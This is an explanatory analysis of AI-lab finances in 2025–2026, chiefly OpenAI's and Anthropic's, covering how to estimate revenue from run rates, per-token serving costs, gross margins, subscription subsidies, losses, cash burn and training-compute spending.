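Call the quarter's revenue Q and the annual pace at the quarter's end P. Let g be the natural logarithm of the quarter's growth factor. For growth of 50 percent the factor is 1.5, so g is about 0.405. If sales grow smoothly, then at a time s before the end of the quarter, with s measured in quarters, the annual pace was P × e^(−gs). Averaging that over the whole quarter, from s = 0 to s = 1, and dividing by four because a quarter is a fourth of a year, gives the revenue:

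Q = (P / 4) × (1 − e^(−g)) / g

Solving for P gives the correction:

P = 4 × Q × g / (1 − e^(−g))

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives the inputs for July to September 2026. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, up almost 50 percent from $6.7 billion in the previous quarter. So:

P = 4 × $10 billion × 0.405 / (1 − 1/1.5) = about $49 billion

OpenAI told investors that its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. Growth explains nearly all of the difference between that figure and the $40 billion found by multiplying the quarter's revenue by four. Someone who ignored growth might have suspected OpenAI of inflating its run rate by 25%. Multiplying $40 billion by the square root of 1.5 gives almost the same answer as the calculation with logarithms, because a quarter's average pace is close to its pace at the midpoint.

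The close match is partly luck. The formula assumes that sales grew at the same rate in both quarters, but OpenAI's growth sped up after the second quarter, when revenue rose only 18 percent. Friar's 70 percent is a better measure of growth within the third quarter and gives an estimate of $51.5 billion. The formula also gives the pace of sales on the last day, while a four-week total reflects the average pace over the last four weeks, which at that growth rate is about 8 percent lower. With both adjustments, the estimate is $47.5 billion, still compatible with "approaching $50 billion".

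The formula also shows that $70 billion could have been a net figure only if sales had grown extraordinarily fast. A lab with $10 billion of revenue in the quarter would have had to multiply its daily sales by about three and a half between the start of July and the end of September to finish at that pace.

### Working back to revenue

More often the outsider knows the run rate and wants the revenue. The first version of the formula does that, and it becomes simpler when there is a run rate for each end of the quarter:

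Q = (end − start) / (4 × ln(end / start))

OpenAI's run rate was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Information. In March 2026 the company said its revenue was $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year. Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* repeated the figure. The formula gives first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion from these two run rates. Later results showed revenue of $6.7 billion after 18 percent growth, which also implies $5.7 billion for the first quarter.

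An estimate made at the start of March would have been slightly less accurate. The Information had put the run rate at $25 billion at the end of February. Extending January and February's growth through March would have given a run rate of $27 billion at the end of the quarter and revenue of $6 billion for the quarter, about 6 percent too high. It is safer to wait for a run rate from after the period than to assume that recent growth will continue.

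By the same arithmetic, quarterly revenue can keep rising after the run rate has stopped growing. If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25 percent more than in the third quarter.

Growth can make a run rate too low or too high as an estimate of a full year's revenue. In 2025 Where's Your Ed At, Zitron's newsletter, credited the writer Westin Lee with the idea of using published run rates to calculate actual revenue. It warned readers not to infer from those run rates that OpenAI had made, or would make, more than $10 billion that year. The latest leaked run rate was then $12 billion. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, because rapid growth in the second half more than made up for lower revenue in earlier months.

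### Adding up revenue from below

A run rate is easier to believe if an outsider can reach roughly the same total by multiplying the number of paying users by the price they pay, then adding usage-based sales and advertising revenue.

OpenAI disclosed most of the figures needed for this estimate in March, when its run rate was about $24 billion. Webull listed more than 50 million paying subscribers and said that enterprise customers accounted for more than 40 percent of revenue. At $20 a month, the standard price of ChatGPT Plus, 50 million subscribers would pay $12 billion a year. Enterprise customers would add 40 percent of $24 billion, or $9.6 billion, which should include most usage-based sales. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* put advertising revenue at $100 million a year, two months after launch. The total is $21.7 billion, about 10 percent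 below the run rate.

This checks only the consumer part, because the enterprise part takes OpenAI's own total as given. To make up the other 60 percent, the 50 million subscribers would have to pay an average of about $24 a month. That's plausible. If 2 percent of them were on ChatGPT's $200 plan and everyone else paid $20, the average would be about $24, though cheaper plans would lower it.

The September figures are harder to reconcile. Wheatley reported that the total run rate grew 77 percent in the quarter (The Information reported 70) and that enterprise grew 107 percent. If enterprise customers still made up 40 percent of the total in June, the run rate from everything else grew from about $17 billion to $27 billion. At $20 a month, that would take about 110 million subscribers, more than twice the number in March. If the enterprise share was already 60 percent in June, 62 million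 subscribers would be enough, but consumer sales must then have fallen by about a fifth during the spring. The true share may be between the two, or OpenAI may have counted different products as "enterprise" in the two figures. A new subscriber count would help resolve the discrepancy. Advertising is too small to explain it, since even ten times its early level would be only 2 percent of the $50 billion run rate.

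### Signs of a bad estimate

A lab can change what its run rate includes without changing the name, so the change is easy to miss. When OpenAI announced a run rate of $10 billion in June 2025, it left out licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to VOV World. By March 2026, in Muppidi's account, it was using total revenue. Comparing the $10 billion with the later $25 billion therefore overstates how fast OpenAI grew.

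Annualizing also magnifies anything unusual in the month a lab chooses. If Acme sells a $0.3 billion license in December, its run rate rises by $3.6 billion, even though the customer pays only once. A popular launch can have a similar effect if people subscribe for a month to try the new model and then cancel. The quarter's revenue, once available, is a good test. If the run rate is well above what the growth formula gives, the lab probably chose an unusually high month.

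Free credits are harder to see from outside. Suppose Acme gives a start-up $1 million of credits and the start-up uses them all in a month. Nobody has paid Acme, so it should not recognize any revenue. But if Acme calculates its run rate from usage at list prices, the credits would add $12 million, and no auditor checks run rates. If a cloud company pays for the credits, Acme receives money, but the start-up may leave when it has to pay its own bills.

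The last sign is sales to companies that the lab or its investors fund. If Acme invests $100 million in a start-up and the start-up spends $60 million of it on Acme's models, Acme's revenue rises by $60 million while its bank balance falls by $40 million, not counting the cost of running the models. The sale may be legitimate, and the start-up may have chosen Acme's models anyway, but an outsider can learn little from it about what customers would pay with their own money.

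PitchBook, which tracks private investments, described Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest investors and its "largest revenue counterparties". Amazon held a stake worth about $74 billion on paper in April, according to Fortune (2026), and it also supplies Anthropic with computing and sells Claude through its cloud service. The revenue may be less circular than this suggests, because when a bank buys Claude through Amazon, the money comes from the bank. The sales to discount are those where Amazon or Google uses Claude itself, or where a start-up pays for Claude with money from either company, but total sales through the two companies' clouds don't separate these from the rest.

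## Estimating what it costs to serve a customer

No lab publishes what it costs to produce one answer. An outsider can estimate it from the price and speed of the hardware, or from a lab's reported totals. Estimates based on hardware usually suggest much higher margins, partly because they leave out the cost of serving users who don't pay.

### The cost of a million tokens

A machine that runs AI models costs money by the hour and produces tokens by the second, so:

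Cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use)

Suppose Acme rents a machine with eight chips for $20 an hour. The machine processes 10,000 tokens a second when busy, and it is busy half the time. It therefore processes 18 million tokens in an average hour, at a cost of $1.11 per million. Doubling the speed would halve the cost to $0.56, and cutting the rent to $14 instead would bring it to $0.78. At the original speed and rent, the cost would be $0.69 if the machine were busy 80 percent of the time and $2.22 if it were busy 25 percent of the time.

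The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes real data for estimating the cost of serving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In tests up to August 2026, its *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* found that each B200, a recent Nvidia chip, handled 1,599 tokens a second while sending each user 50 tokens a second. Eight B200s would handle about 12,800 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip costs $1.73 an hour for a large cloud company that owns its chips. At that rate, a million tokens cost $0.30 if the chips are never idle.

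A lab that rents will pay more, but it's hard to say how much. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a market price of $3.68 for a B200, and Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median posted price of $5.45 in November 2026 for the newest group of chips, which includes the B200. With the same speed in the formula, the hourly price alone changes the answer threefold:

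| Price per chip-hour | What the price represents | Always busy | Busy half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.73 | Cost to a large cloud company that owns the chip | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| $2.60 | Retail rental, in SemiAnalysis' cost model | $0.45 | $0.90 |
| $3.68 | Market index for the B200 | $0.64 | $1.28 |
| $5.45 | Median posted price, newest chips, no commitment | $0.95 | $1.89 |

Rents don't reliably fall as chips age, either. The rent on one-year contracts for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, rose 40 percent between October 2025 and spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026).

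### What changes the speed

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If it does this for only one user, most of its computing power sits idle. **Batching** means producing the next token for many users in the same pass. Umans AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives one provider's measurements. The provider's machine produced 422 tokens a second with one user and 10,397 with 256 users, so the cost of each token fell by 96 percent. Each user's text arrived about 30 percent more slowly, and the typical wait for the first word rose from a quarter of a second to 12 seconds.

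A lab can therefore give each user faster responses by running smaller batches, but this makes each token much more expensive to serve. On one type of Nvidia system, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a Chinese open-weight model at $0.11 per million tokens when each user gets 47 tokens a second, and $1.22 when each gets 88. An outsider who knows the model and the chip but not the speed could be wrong about the cost by a factor of eleven.

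**Output tokens** also cost more than input tokens, because a model can read all the words of a question at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second for each eight-chip machine. It put output at $0.20 per million tokens, which implies a rent of about $16 an hour per machine. At that rent, input cost about $0.09 per million. The $0.30 for DeepSeek V4 Pro is an average over eight input tokens for every output token, so it isn't comparable with a lab's price for output alone.

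**Cached text** is input that the model has already processed. An agent sends much the same growing file of text at every step, and the lab can store its earlier calculations instead of repeating them. Nishball and colleagues found that their own use of Claude Code involved about 300 input tokens for each output token, with at least 90 percent of the input coming from the cache. Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.7 were $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. For 270 cached tokens, 30 new ones and one of output, the average price per million is:

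(270 × $0.50 + 30 × $5 + 1 × $25) / 301 = $1.03

Nishball and colleagues arrived at $0.99. Multiplying this customer's tokens by the $25 headline price would overstate Anthropic's revenue by a factor of about 25. Caching also lowers the cost of serving tokens. For coding sessions served mostly from the cache, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* measured $0.06 per million tokens on the B200, about a third of the cost at a similar speed without caching.

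**Long reasoning** raises the cost of serving a customer. Many models write out their working before they answer, so a 500-token reply may take 5,000 tokens to produce. Customers who pay per token pay for the working, but the lab bears the cost for free and flat-fee users. Very long conversations are also expensive because their stored calculations take up memory, which leaves room for fewer people in each batch. One estimate in the discussion of a LessWrong post, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, is that a lab might have to charge $10 to $25 per million output tokens to break even on conversations a million tokens long. At $25, Opus 4.7 would earn little or nothing on those conversations and much more on short ones.

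All these figures go out of date quickly, and an estimate based on a benchmark from summer 2026 could easily be wrong by half. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* showed that the cost of running GLM 5.2 and 5.3 on the B200 had fallen 53 percent since 2 October, while the cost on a competing AMD chip had risen 7 percent.

### DeepSeek's figures for one day

DeepSeek's calculation for 27–28 February 2025 is still useful because the company published the inputs. It used an average of 226.75 machines with eight chips each, and assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*:

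226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

The technology site The Decoder reported that the machines processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3 percent of them from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens. The average cost was therefore $0.11 per million tokens. *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Mishra, 2025) gives the prices behind the theoretical income. At $0.14 per million for cached input, $0.55 for new input and $2.19 for output, the day's tokens were worth about $48,000, $146,000 and $368,000. The total matches DeepSeek's $562,027 almost exactly.

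The famous 545 percent compares profit with cost. As a gross margin, which compares profit with revenue, it is 85 percent.

DeepSeek's costs look lower than most companies' would because it moved machines to research at night, when fewer people were using its models, and so did not count them as idle. Paying for the peak of 278 machines all day would have raised the bill by 23 percent. The $2 rent was an assumption, and the calculation leaves out staff and training. DeepSeek needed to collect only 15.5 percent of the theoretical income to cover the computing, but it never published its actual revenue, so we don't know whether it did.

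The speeds themselves seem sound, because LMSYS came close to them on similar chips with publicly available software. LMSYS calculated that its output tokens cost about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model.

### From tokens to gross margin

Applying these numbers to OpenAI or Anthropic requires guessing the size of their models, which neither company discloses. Large models usually use only some of their parameters for each token, and the cost rises roughly with the number used. A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 uses 650 billion per token, compared with about 50 billion for most open-weight models. Multiplying the $0.30 cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro by thirteen, the ratio between those two figures, gives $3.90. At $5 for input and $25 for output, with eight input tokens for each output token and no caching, the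 average price is $7.22, so the gross margin would be 46 percent. If the machines were busy only half the time, the same sale would lose money. The post uses different hardware assumptions and gets margins of 83 to 89 percent on sales to developers.

When reasonable guesses produce anything from a loss to 89 percent, reported totals are a better place to start. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 33 percent in 2025, down from 40 percent in 2024 and well short of its 46 percent target, because it had to buy expensive computing at short notice, according to The Decoder. Sacra puts its inference bill for the year at $8.4 billion. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that about $4.5 billion of inference was for paying users. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue. With revenue of $13.07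 billion, the gross margin depends heavily on which of these costs go into it:

| Costs counted against OpenAI's 2025 revenue | $ billion | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | 4.5 | 66% |
| Inference for paying users, plus Microsoft's share | 7.1 | 46% |
| Inference for all users | 8.4 | 36% |
| Inference for all users, plus Microsoft's share | 11.0 | 16% |

Counting the cost of free users' computing as marketing, as Acme did, rather than as cost of revenue raises the margin by 30 points, but the size of the increase is uncertain. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that 910 million free users cost about $2.9 billion a year to serve, or roughly $3.20 each, which would make the increase 22 points.

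To estimate how much cash a lab needs, it is safer to use the full inference bill, including the cost of serving free users. There is a fair argument for counting that cost as marketing, since some people who try ChatGPT for free later subscribe. But a lab can't easily pause this spending, because it would lose most of its users if it switched off its free version.

OpenAI's leaked accounts show a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, for a margin of 43 percent. That is closest to the table's figure for paying users plus Microsoft's share, which suggests that the accountants recorded most of the free users' computing elsewhere. TechSpot noted that sales and marketing costs also jumped in 2025, which is consistent with this. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that about 81 percent of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft. That is also consistent, but Microsoft supplied much of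 the computing too, so the money could have been for its share or for computing. Without the notes to the accounts, this explanation remains a guess.

Sevilla and colleagues leave Microsoft's share out of their margin estimate. They acknowledge that accounting rules would normally include it, but argue that it divides profits between two companies and is not a cost of running a model. Leaving it out makes sense when judging whether AI models in general can be profitable, but it should be included when judging whether OpenAI can pay its bills, at least until the payments end. According to Sacra, the revised agreement caps the payments and ends them in 2030.

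### Subscribers who use more than they pay for

Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use, unlike customers who pay per token. When SemiAnalysis tested the labs' subscriptions in June 2026, a $200 Claude plan gave up to $8,000 of tokens a month at list prices, and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*.

The lab breaks even when the fee equals the cost of the tokens used, so the break-even point depends on how much of the list price goes on computing:

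| Computing as a share of list price | Claude, $200 plan: break-even use | ChatGPT, $200 plan: break-even use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% of the limit | 14% of the limit |
| 25% (SemiAnalysis' assumption) | 10% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.9% |

Critics and defenders of the labs draw opposite conclusions from this test. DSHR (2026), a sceptical technology blog, calls the 25 percent assumption implausible and describes the plans as subsidies of up to 40 and 70 times. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) argues that no business would give away 70 times its price unless the list price were almost all profit. CodeSOTA supports this with a simulation of serving costs, but the simulation relies on DeepSeek's disclosure, and DeepSeek's model may be much cheaper to run than OpenAI's.

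Neither conclusion follows from the limits alone, because the cost of serving subscribers also depends on how much of their limits they use. On SemiAnalysis' assumption, a subscriber who used all of the $200-a-month Claude plan would cost Anthropic $2,000 a month. If one subscriber in ten did that, the plan would break even only if the other nine used nothing.

There is no public count of how many subscribers cost more to serve than they pay, but there are individual cases. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison counted $2,180 of tokens at list prices in 30 days on two subscriptions that cost $200 together, and called this moderately heavy use. If computing cost the labs a quarter of the list price, serving this use would cost them about $545. They would break even only if computing cost about 9 percent of the list price.

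Willison also reported that enterprise customers now pay the per-token prices, whereas the plans in the test were flat-fee subscriptions. This limits the damage from the subsidy and undercuts DSHR's claim that Anthropic gives its enterprise customers the 40-fold discount.

### Whether GPT-5 earned back its costs

Even if a lab earns a good margin on serving a model, that margin has to cover the cost of developing it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have suggested that each of their models earns back its own costs, as Acme's did. Sevilla and colleagues tested whether this was true of GPT-5.

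There were no figures for GPT-5 by itself, so this estimate covers everything OpenAI sold between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Revenue over those four months was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, a margin of about 30 percent. Staff, marketing and administration used up that profit, so OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research and before paying Microsoft.

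Sevilla and colleagues derived the 30 percent from OpenAI's reported 33 percent for the whole year, so it is not independent evidence about the margin. They assigned inference costs to GPT-5's months in proportion to revenue, then added some spending on other equipment. The staff figure is even less reliable, because it assumes that 40 percent of pay went to running models and the rest to research.

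The more original part of their work compares the $2 billion in gross profit with research costs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months between releasing its earlier model o3 and GPT-5. At the same rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months, rather than the four it had, to earn that back.

Sevilla and colleagues admit that their choice of four months of research is arbitrary. GPT-5 drew on earlier work that the $5 billion leaves out, and some of that $5 billion went to later models. The calculation also ends on the day GPT-5.2 came out, although most customers presumably stayed and kept paying. A subscriber GPT-5 attracted could be worth a good deal to OpenAI for years.

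Newer estimates put margins higher. Sacra reports that OpenAI projected spending $14.1 billion on inference in 2026. Zitron's *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* gives the company's revenue goal as $30 billion. Together, these figures imply a margin of 53 percent, in line with The Decoder's report that OpenAI expected at least 52 percent in future. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's inference margin rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in roughly the first four months of 2026. But outsiders can't easily check that estimate, because SemiAnalysis sells the detailed model behind it.

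Even a 70 percent margin would not have covered the $5 billion of research behind GPT-5. In its four months on sale, the model would have earned $3.2 billion at a 53 percent margin and $4.2 billion at 70 percent. It needed a margin of about 83 percent to cover the research. Selling the model for longer, or to more people, would have helped at least as much as raising the margin.

### Do labs lose money on every request?

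People most often support this claim by citing OpenAI's operating loss, which also includes the cost of research that OpenAI would have to pay for even if nobody sent a request. Zitron reported that this loss was $1.22 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, on an adjusted basis.

An older figure is stronger evidence. Tunguz's *Revenue per Megawatt* puts Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 at −94 percent, which means Anthropic spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of sales. If that is right, people who said at the time that the average request lost money were correct about one of the biggest labs.

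By 2025, OpenAI's revenue exceeded its inference bill, even with free users included. Companies that host models they did not train sell little except inference, so their margins are also informative. Nishball and colleagues say that margins at several of these companies are widening. Analysts disagree about which customers are most profitable, but most put the margin on paid use above zero. PitchBook suggested in June 2026 that Anthropic might make only 15 to 25 percent on its heaviest developers but more than 60 percent on light subscribers. The programmer Sean Goedecke thinks that sales to developers are very profitable and that nearly unlimited subscriptions are almost certainly not. These views are compatible if the profitable subscribers are the ones who rarely log in.

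Free requests lose money, though advertising offsets some of the loss. OpenAI's advertising revenue reached a run rate of $1 billion in August 2026, according to Sacra, while computing for free users cost somewhere between $2.9 billion and $4 billion in 2025.

So labs lose money on free users and their heaviest subscribers, but not on the average paid request. Adding customers therefore doesn't necessarily bring a lab closer to bankruptcy. A new customer who pays per token probably helps cover the cost of research, while a million new free users probably add about $3 million a year to the lab's costs.

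## Estimating research spending, losses and cash burn

Research is OpenAI's largest cost. It came to $19.18 billion in 2025, more than three times the company's gross profit of $5.6 billion.

### OpenAI's accounts, line by line

The leaked accounts that Zitron published cover two years and show how much of each 2025 cost went to Microsoft:

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | To Microsoft, 2025 | Microsoft's share |
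|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5× | – | – |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8× | 6.05 | 81% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5× | 10.59 | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2× | 0.53 | 9% |
| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7× | 0.04 | 3% |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 | 2.7× | 17.2 | 51% |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4× | – | – |

Revenue grew faster than every cost except sales and marketing, so the operating loss fell from 237 percent of revenue to 160 percent. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) called this a slight improvement. The loss still grew by $12 billion.

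OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, or about 77 days of that year's purchases. The $7.2 billion it owed in September 2026 was about 66 days' worth, so the debt probably grew because OpenAI was buying more rather than paying more slowly. SoftBank and Microsoft, both investors in OpenAI, also provided $1.17 billion of its revenue, or 9 percent.

Gross margin calculated from OpenAI's accounts rose from 28 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025, while the adjusted margin that The Decoder reported fell. Both could be right if OpenAI moved the cost of computing for free users out of cost of revenue in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that inference cost $1.8 billion in 2024. Adding Microsoft's 20 percent share of revenue gives $2.5 billion, which is nearly all of that year's cost of revenue. The same calculation for 2025 gives $3.5 billion more than the cost of revenue in the accounts.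 Sales and marketing expenses rose by enough that they could include the missing computing costs. But only $0.5 billion of those expenses went to Microsoft, so other suppliers would have had to provide most of the missing computing.

### Why the same year shows losses of $60 billion and $8 billion

Most of the difference between the published losses for 2025 comes from items that have little to do with running OpenAI:

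| OpenAI, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Revaluation of convertible interests and warrants | +41.55 |
| Interest and other items (by subtraction) | −2.12 |
| **Net loss of the whole group** | **60.35** |
| Share of noncontrolling members | −17.87 |
| Share of redeemable noncontrolling interests | −3.95 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **38.53** |

The revaluation works like the one on Acme's notes. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) explained that until OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its investors held rights that could convert into shares, and accounting rules treated those rights as debts. The debts grew when OpenAI's valuation rose. A source told the *Financial Times* that the charge should not recur.

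Zitron wrote that OpenAI "removed" the next two items, and he declined to guess what they meant, but the terms are standard. If Acme owned 70 percent of a subsidiary that lost $10 billion, Acme's accounts would include the full loss and then assign $3 billion of it to the subsidiary's other owners. Those owners hold a noncontrolling interest, which is redeemable if they can make the company buy it back. The assignment divides the loss among the owners but doesn't reduce it, so OpenAI's whole group lost $60.35 billion, up from $8.84 billion in 2024.

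The lowest figure, about $8 billion, comes from the *Financial Times*. It leaves out the revaluation and other non-cash items, including pay in shares and Microsoft computing credits. Microsoft had provided part of its investment as credits for its cloud service, so OpenAI recorded an expense when it used them but paid no cash.

Subtracting the revaluation, which the *Financial Times* put at roughly $30 billion, from the $38.5 billion net loss is not a sound way to reach $8 billion, because it would leave only $0.5 billion for pay in shares and credits together. Pay in shares alone cost $2.5 billion in the first half of the year, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*. The $30 billion also doesn't match the $41.55 billion in the accounts. It may exclude the warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) or the part of the charge that fell to the noncontrolling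 owners.

The operating loss is a better starting point because it excludes the revaluation. The operating loss was $20.92 billion and the cash burn was $8 billion, so about $12.9 billion of the costs used no cash. If pay in shares continued at its first-half pace, it accounts for $5 billion of that. Microsoft's credits probably make up much of the remaining $7.9 billion, along with depreciation and bills that OpenAI had not yet paid, but the leaked figures don't give the value of the credits.

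OpenAI's cash burn for 2025 was also $8 billion, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The two figures may be the same number under different names, or they may match by chance, since cash burn normally includes equipment purchases and customers' advance payments, and an adjusted loss does not.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* described the excluded items as costs that should be one-time. Only the revaluation fits that description. OpenAI pays its staff in shares every year, and it will have to buy the same computing with cash once its credits run out.

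Estimates of runway depend on whether they use the operating loss or cash burn. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* compared about $25 billion of cash at the end of 2025 with the operating loss and got roughly one year. Using the $8 billion cash burn instead gives three years. The shorter estimate was much closer, since without new funding the cash would have run out in the second half of 2026.

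### Losses and cash burn in 2026

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss has grown each quarter this year, though more slowly than revenue in the latest one. The first-quarter loss below is a calculation from the reported margin of −122 percent, and Dina gives the other two:

| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Adjusted operating loss, $ billion | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 5.7 | 7.0 | $1.22 |
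| April–June | 6.7 | 10.1 | $1.50 |
| July–September | 10.0 | 10.9 | $1.09 |

OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, while its adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. Its margin still improved, because it had previously been spending $2.50 for every dollar of revenue.

OpenAI's third-quarter loss, including pay in shares, was about $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. If share pay is the only difference between this figure and the loss without it, OpenAI gave its staff $2.6 billion in shares in three months, slightly more than in the whole first half of 2025.

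Cash burn changed much more abruptly. By 杨's account, it was $3.7 billion in the first quarter, about half the adjusted loss. But The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the full-year figure at $45 billion, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other nine months. That averages $13.8 billion a quarter, more than the adjusted loss in either the second or the third quarter.

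杨 attributes the outflow mainly to large computing contracts and hardware, including a custom AI chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device. A company can pay for these long before the cost appears in its accounts, as Acme did with its servers. No public breakdown shows how much was spent on each.

OpenAI's 2025 operating loss turned out to be a better guide to 2026 than its 2025 cash burn. If the adjusted loss for October to December matches the previous quarter's and pay in shares runs at $2.6 billion a quarter all year, the operating loss for 2026 would be about $49 billion, 2.4 times the 2025 figure. Cash burn would be 5.6 times the 2025 figure, rising from 38 percent of the operating loss to about 92 percent. An outsider who doubled or tripled the 2025 burn of $8 billion to allow for growth would have greatly underestimated burn in 2026.

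### Forecasts that moved

OpenAI's own forecast was also too low, by $20 billion:

| Date of forecast | Cash burn in 2026 | Cash burn in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $25 billion | – |
| June 2026, as given by Cape Fear Advisors | $25–27 billion | $57–63 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion |

OpenAI now expects $35 billion of revenue for the year, about $5 billion more than it had planned, so weak sales didn't cause the miss. If we treat revenue as cash received, its expected cash spending rose from $55 billion to $80 billion. Pritchard (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* that an earlier projection had burn reaching this level only in 2028.

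But the forecast for 2027 has fallen, so the total for the two years has barely changed. The June figures total $82 billion to $90 billion, and the December figures total $85 billion. OpenAI may have brought forward payments it had planned for 2027, which would be less worrying than a permanent rise in spending. The evidence for this is weak, however, because Cape Fear Advisors gave no source for the June range.

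It is also possible that the 2027 forecast is too optimistic about sales. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion, and its run rate was still around $50 billion at the end of November. The growth formula for a run rate also works for a whole year, without the division by four:

Revenue = (end − start) / ln(end / start)

If OpenAI starts 2027 at a run rate of $50 billion, it would need to end the year at about $190 billion to take in $105 billion during the year. Its run rate would have to grow nearly 12 percent a month, after two months of almost no growth. The forecasts of $105 billion in revenue and $40 billion in cash burn imply about $145 billion of spending in 2027. If OpenAI commits to that spending and revenue falls far short, it will burn much more than $40 billion.

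Dina reported on a July presentation that forecast negative free cash flow (burn including equipment) of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, the $85 billion for the first two years leaves $193 billion for the last three, an average of $64 billion a year. OpenAI's forecasts therefore don't show burn falling steadily after 2026.

### Estimating research computing from chips

For a lab without leaked accounts, an outsider can start from the cost of training a single model. One method is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly rent. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 an hour. It based the number of chips partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Taking a middle value for each gives:

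63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = about $390 million

Using the low values for all three inputs gives $130 million, and using the high values gives $1.2 billion. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but an estimate of this kind could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The other method starts from the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula:

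Cost = operations / (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A run of 10²⁶ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second takes 112 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilization, and costs about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu's ranges for the first stage of training, 15 to 35 percent utilization and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, give a cost between $120 million and $560 million.

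Both methods estimate the cost of the final training run, which produces the finished model, but labs spend much more on research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, combining a reported $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research. The $2 billion is a guess, because the reports gave $1 billion of research computing "amortized", or spread, over several years, and Epoch AI assumed two years. About $500 million of the $5 billion went on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

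The audited accounts, which leaked later, are compatible with this estimate. They show $7.81 billion for research of all kinds in 2024, which would leave $2.8 billion for staff and everything else. But the estimate relies on documents shown to investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the end of that year.

OpenAI owed Microsoft $10.59 billion for research costs in 2025, which Zitron thought was most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models. If the split was similar to that of 2024, final training runs accounted for only about $1 billion of it.

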